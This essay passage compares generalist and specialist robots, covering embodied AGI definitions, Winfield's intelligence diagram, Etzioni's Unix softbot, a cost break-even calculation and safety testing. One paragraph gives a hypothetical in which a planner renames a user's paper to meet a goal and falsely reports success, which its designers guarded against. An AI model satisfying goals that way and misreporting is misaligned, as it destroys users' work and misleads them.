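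Other researchers have proposed separate definitions of AGI for robots. *Physical AI* (2026) reserves the term "physical AGI" for machines that act effectively across tasks, environments and bodies, and learn what they don't know, without anyone redesigning them for each task. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) describes five levels, and robots at the highest level would meet a wide range of everyday human needs.

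Graded definitions of generality suit robots better than a choice between narrow and general. A robot vacuum cleaner does one job, a warehouse robot does a few, and Physical Intelligence's π0.7 does dozens, so π0.7 fits neither category well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for using only these two categories and proposed five levels of generality, based on how wide a range of tasks an agent has mastered.

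### Rating bodies, swarms and learning separately

All these definitions ignore what a well-built body can do by itself. In *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?*, Winfield (2017) proposes rating robots and animals on four kinds of intelligence. Morphological intelligence comes from the body, as in McGeer's passive walker. Swarm intelligence appears when many individuals follow local rules without a leader, as ants do when they build a nest. Individual intelligence covers reflexes and what an individual learns by trial and error. Social intelligence is the ability to learn from others.

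Winfield draws each machine or animal as a shape on a diagram with four arms, for body, individual intelligence, social learning and swarming. Humans score on all four, the crocodile on all but swarming, and the ant on all but social learning. None of the robots scores on more than two. A Mars rover scores only for its body, because its jointed suspension lets it climb over rocks without a program for it. A driverless car scores high for individual intelligence and low for its body, which gets credit for the tyres and suspension. Winfield attributes the robots' narrow range to laboratories, which tend to work on one kind of intelligence at a time.

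Winfield calls the scores crude guesses, and the pattern depends on which animals and robots he chose. He suggests making the scores more objective by counting the actions available to a machine at each moment, but recognises that the count depends on how an action is defined. Suppose a robot has two motors with 21 speeds each, and its program chooses between avoiding, wandering and exploring. It has 21² = 441 possible actions if we count motor commands and three if we count behaviours.

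Even so, the diagram preserves information that would be lost if the four scores were added into one. Two robots may do the same job equally well, one because of its legs and the other because of its software, and an engineer who wants to improve them needs to know the source of each one's performance. A single total would also favour a robot that scores on several arms, even if the job needs only one.

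### Whether simple bodies had to come first

Claim B, that the route to human-level intelligence starts with simple embodied machines, is also about AGI. Etzioni disputed it in *Intelligence without Robots*, complaining that Brooks's robots pulled AI research towards the mechanics of seeing and moving and away from what he considered its core problems, such as planning. He wanted researchers to build "softbots", software robots that act in a real computer system instead of a room.

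In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal describe a softbot they named Rodney, presumably after Brooks. Rodney worked in the Unix operating system. Its sensors were commands such as ls, which lists files, and its motors were commands such as mv, which moves or renames them. A user could ask it to compress, at midnight, every file larger than 10 megabytes that hadn't changed for a week. Rodney then worked out which commands to use, ran them and tried something else if they failed.

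Rodney couldn't have a complete model of its world. Nobody knew the names of all the files on all the machines it could reach, and people kept renaming and deleting them, so it had to look things up while planning. Etzioni and colleagues could therefore study two of the difficulties that Brooks emphasised, incomplete knowledge and a world that changes by itself, without paying for wheels and sonars. They left out noisy sensors and awkward shapes, which they called "thorny, but peripheral", although these problems aren't peripheral for someone building a robot.

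Language models have since settled much of the dispute in Etzioni's favour. They learned mostly from text and were not developed from insect-like or reptile-like machines. In his essay on dexterity, Brooks acknowledges that they became fluent without the grounding in physical experience that everyone had expected them to need, and says the change made most researchers' heads spin, including his own. He adds that Alan Turing considered the embodied route in 1948. Turing thought that replacing a man part by part with machinery, and letting the result roam the countryside, would be a sure way to build a thinking machine, but too hard at the time.

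The outcome supports Etzioni's argument that AI research doesn't have to be based on robots, but it doesn't vindicate his methods, since Rodney relied on a planner and on hand-written descriptions of commands.

Defenders of claim B have two replies. The first is that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models were trained on a record of bodily experience. A model trained on a million descriptions of dropped glasses has some information about gravity without having dropped anything. This is true, and it helps to explain why text was enough. But in this reply human bodies are a source of data, while claim B was about the machines that researchers would have to build.

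The other reply is that robots still lack animal-level competence. Winfield pointed out that all animals find food, escape predators and find mates, and some build nests or migrate, while no robot of 2017 had even a small fraction of these skills. Robots have improved since, but none could look after itself in a forest for a year. A shortage of training data may be one reason. According to the summary of a talk by the roboticist Ken Goldberg in ICRA's *Plenary Sessions* (2026), a modern vision-language model is trained on data equivalent to roughly 100,000 years of physical experience. Toyota's large behaviour models were trained on 1,700 hours of recordings, which is about ten weeks, or roughly half a million times less.

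This reply shows that human-level intelligence in the full sense, including a human's physical abilities, hasn't arrived, but it gives little support to Brooks's order of work. The robots that now fold laundry and make espresso use networks that were trained on images and text before they learned to move arms. That is nearly the reverse of starting with insect-level intelligence and adding reasoning last. The small networks that make robots walk fit Brooks's approach better, but nobody has developed one into a system that can do mathematics.

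Claim B is false if it means that simple embodied machines have to come before advanced reasoning. It is harder to test the weaker claim that starting with such machines is one workable route, because the success of another route doesn't show that this one would have failed. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether some cognitive tasks need knowledge that a machine can get only through a body.

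### The universe of tasks

Robot builders still have to decide how general their machines should be. In autumn 2026 two teams debated the question at IROS, one of the largest robotics conferences. The moderators, Ken Goldberg and Andrea Bajcsy, defined generalist robots as those that can do everything humans can, and specialist robots as those that can do specific tasks reliably and quickly. Specialists already work in factories and warehouses, while generalists in this sense don't exist yet.

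Mason (2026), in *Should robots be generalists or specialists?*, recounts his three-minute case for specialists. He pictured a universe of every task anyone might ask a robot to do, where each robot has a blob covering the tasks within its scope. A welding robot's blob is small, while a generalist's is big and covers the same tasks as a human's. Animals have blobs too. An octopus's overlaps with a human's, but each covers tasks the other doesn't.

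Mason argued that some robots should be generalists but not all, in a mix that depends on the application. In a kitchen, for example, the cook is the generalist, and the dishwasher, rice cooker and blender are the specialists. He compared saying that all robots should be generalists to saying that all animals should be humans, which is silly because evolution has fitted different species to different niches.

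The kitchen example is a better argument for specialized robots than the animal examples are. One species can't copy another's abilities, so an ant gains nothing from what an octopus can do. Robots can share software, and one company can spread the cost of a general design over thousands of jobs, which evolution can't do. The kitchen example avoids this problem because people who can wash dishes by hand still buy dishwashers.

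The picture also leaves out how well a robot does each task. A generalist's blob could cover welding completely even if the generalist welds at half the speed of the small robot and at ten times the price. To choose between them, a factory would need to know how well each robot does its tasks and at what price, as well as which tasks it can do.

### One humanoid for millions of tasks

The companies that build humanoids argue most confidently for general-purpose robots. Brooks quotes Figure's chief executive, who says the world could have either millions of types of robots, each with its own task, or "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks".

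The argument for giving robots a human shape is that people have built homes, tools and workplaces to fit themselves. A robot with roughly the same height, reach and hands as a person could use existing stairs, door handles and vacuum cleaners. Robots like those in car factories need workplaces designed around them, and many businesses can't afford that or don't have the space. Brooks, though skeptical of humanoids, acknowledges that one could take over an existing job without anyone having to change how the work is done.

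A generalist also suits jobs that are too rare to justify a dedicated machine. Nobody will design a robot for getting a ball out of a gutter, but a household has hundreds of such jobs in a year. Together they may take more time than the few jobs that have their own appliances. When the household's needs change, because a child is born or somebody breaks a leg, the owner of a generalist can give it new instructions instead of buying another machine.

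A third argument is that a robot that does many tasks collects useful data faster than one that repeats a single task, if experience from one task helps with the next. In an earlier debate, reported in MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued that robots need large-scale learning from data to work reliably in the real world, because physics gives clean models only for controlled environments. The Toyota trials support the argument up to a point, since training on many tasks reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a new one.

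Hardware has also improved quickly. In AIhub's *Are humanoids the future of embodied AI?* (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin says that 55 humanoid teams competed at that year's RoboCup, an international robot soccer tournament, and that people no longer had to follow the robots in case they fell. From 2028, all RoboCup soccer will be for humanoids.

But Biswas doesn't think humanoids are the right choice for most jobs today. To move a block, a wheeled robot only has to plan positions, because its base is stable. A humanoid also has to plan forces and accelerations to keep its balance. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol suggests in the same conversation that generality might come from many task-specific robots working together.

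Figure's choice between millions of robot types and one humanoid leaves out most of the options, including a general model in specialised bodies. Physical Intelligence already sells its models to customers with very different machines, including a wheel loader, so a company could share software and data across its robots without giving them all two legs. The arguments from rare jobs and shared learning support general software, and only the argument from stairs and door handles supports a human shape. Even then, a wheeled base with two arms would be enough for a home on one floor.

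### A break-even sum

Whether one generalist is cheaper than several specialists depends on how many tasks there are and how long each takes. The figures in this calculation are illustrative.

Suppose each task needs its own specialist robot, which costs $20,000, including installation. A generalist costs $100,000, plus $4,000 to teach it each task. For n tasks, the specialists cost 20,000n dollars and the generalist costs 100,000 + 4,000n dollars. The costs are equal when n = 100,000/16,000 = 6.25, so the generalist is cheaper for seven or more tasks.

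This assumes that one generalist has time for everything. Suppose it can work 20 hours a day and takes twice as long as a specialist on each task. If a specialist needs two hours a day for its task, the generalist needs four, so a business has to buy one generalist for every five tasks. If a specialist needs only half an hour, the generalist needs an hour and can do 20 tasks.

| Number of tasks | Specialists | Generalists, two-hour tasks | Generalists, half-hour tasks |
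|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| 10 | $200,000 | $240,000 | $140,000 |
| 20 | $400,000 | $480,000 | $180,000 |

If each task takes two hours, generalists never become cheaper than specialists, however many tasks there are. If each takes half an hour, a single generalist costs less than half as much as 20 specialists. The case for a generalist therefore depends on having many short jobs, as in a home, and doesn't apply to a welding line that runs all day.

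Failures also affect the break-even point. Suppose each task comes up 300 times a year, the generalist fails 5 percent of the time and the specialist 1 percent, and each failure costs $50 to fix. The generalist then has 12 more failures a year on each task, which cost $3,000 over five years. The break-even point for half-hour tasks rises from seven tasks to eight. If each failure cost $500, the extra failures would cost $30,000 per task over five years, more than the price of a specialist, and the generalist would never break even.

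Manufacturers face a similar calculation. If designing a specialist costs $5 million and designing a generalist costs $5 billion, the generalist has to replace 1,000 kinds of specialist to be worth designing. But the design cost per machine depends on how many are sold. It is 10 cents for a robot vacuum cleaner that sells 50 million units and $10,000 for a specialist robot that sells 500. For a generalist that sells a million, it is $5,000. On these figures, cheap specialists would still do the common jobs and generalists would do the rare ones, which is roughly how Mason's kitchen already works.

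General-purpose machines may also cost more to run. The world-model theorems imply that a machine must contain more knowledge of its world as its range of goals grows, and it has to store that knowledge on board or fetch it through a network. A price comparison that includes only the machines' bodies would omit this running cost.

### Testing a limited machine

A limited machine is easier to test because it has fewer tasks. To be 95 percent confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts at a task, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At five minutes each, that takes one robot 250 hours. A generalist with 1,000 tasks would need 250,000 hours, which a hundred robots could complete in three and a half months of nonstop work. This is expensive but possible. However, the testers would have to start again after each significant change to the model, and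 they can't test tasks that owners will think of later.

An engineer can prove what a very small program will do, rather than only test it, through formal verification. The three-rule program for clearing cups depends on two facts: whether the hand holds a cup and whether a cup on the table is in view. These facts have only four combinations, so an engineer can check in a minute that the robot never reaches for a second cup while it holds one. By contrast, a camera image of 448 by 448 pixels has 2²⁰⁰⁷⁰⁴ possible values even if each pixel is only black or white. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks without trying every input, but the methods work best on small networks.

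Limits on a robot's body may matter more for safety than limits on its program. A robot vacuum cleaner that weighs 3.5 kilograms and moves at 30 centimetres a second carries about 0.16 joules of energy, so it can't hit anyone hard even if its software fails. A 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor releases about 530 joules if it falls, more than 3,000 times as much.

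K. Eric Drexler made a broader version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources, instead of one agent with its own goals. A translation service, for example, does not need to plan beyond the document it is translating. People could then have very capable AI for almost any purpose without building a system that pursues open-ended aims in the world.

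But narrow machines can do terrible harm. The Therac-25 was built only for radiation therapy. According to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation, it gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and some of them died. Earlier models had mechanical and electrical safeguards that would have protected these patients, but the makers of the Therac-25 had relied on software instead.

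A limited agent can also carry out its instructions in a harmful way. Rodney had no body and could use only a few dozen commands, but its designers still had to guard against this. Etzioni and colleagues give the example of asking it to find the file called "core-dump", which holds debugging data. A planner whose only goal is for a file to have that name could rename somebody's paper and report success. If the next instruction is to delete the file, the paper is lost. Etzioni and colleagues prevented this by marking some goals as things to find out, which Rodney had to achieve without changing the facts in question, and others as things to leave alone.

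Proofs and tests also hold only under the assumed conditions. Suppose an engineer assumes a dry floor and proves that a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second can always stop within half a metre. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, it needs 19 centimetres. If someone has just mopped the floor and the coefficient falls to 0.15, it needs 76 centimetres. The proof is still valid, but its assumption no longer holds. A simple robot cannot detect this unless its designer gave it a sensor for wet floors, whereas a generalist might recognise the mop and bucket and slow down.

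Limited machines can also combine into a general system, as Hauert's teams of task-specific robots and Drexler's services are meant to. Ten machines that share a building form 45 pairs, and 30 machines form 435. Each pair can interact in ways that nobody tested. For instance, one robot may wait in a corridor for a lift to empty while another waits in the lift for the corridor to clear, even though both are working as designed. When a language model directs such machines, it can also combine their skills into sequences that none of the designers considered, so testers lose much of the benefit of keeping each machine simple.

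Testers of generalist robots don't yet have an agreed standard to test against. The workshop *Rethinking What It Means to be "Safe" for Generalist Robots* asks what a formal definition of safety should assume and whether existing methods would still hold under it. A rule that keeps a robot's hand away from people works for a welding arm behind a fence, but not for a robot that has to help someone out of a chair. Engineers can still limit the force and speed of a general-purpose robot's arms with hardware that its model can't override, though an arm too weak to hurt anyone may also be too weak to lift a person.
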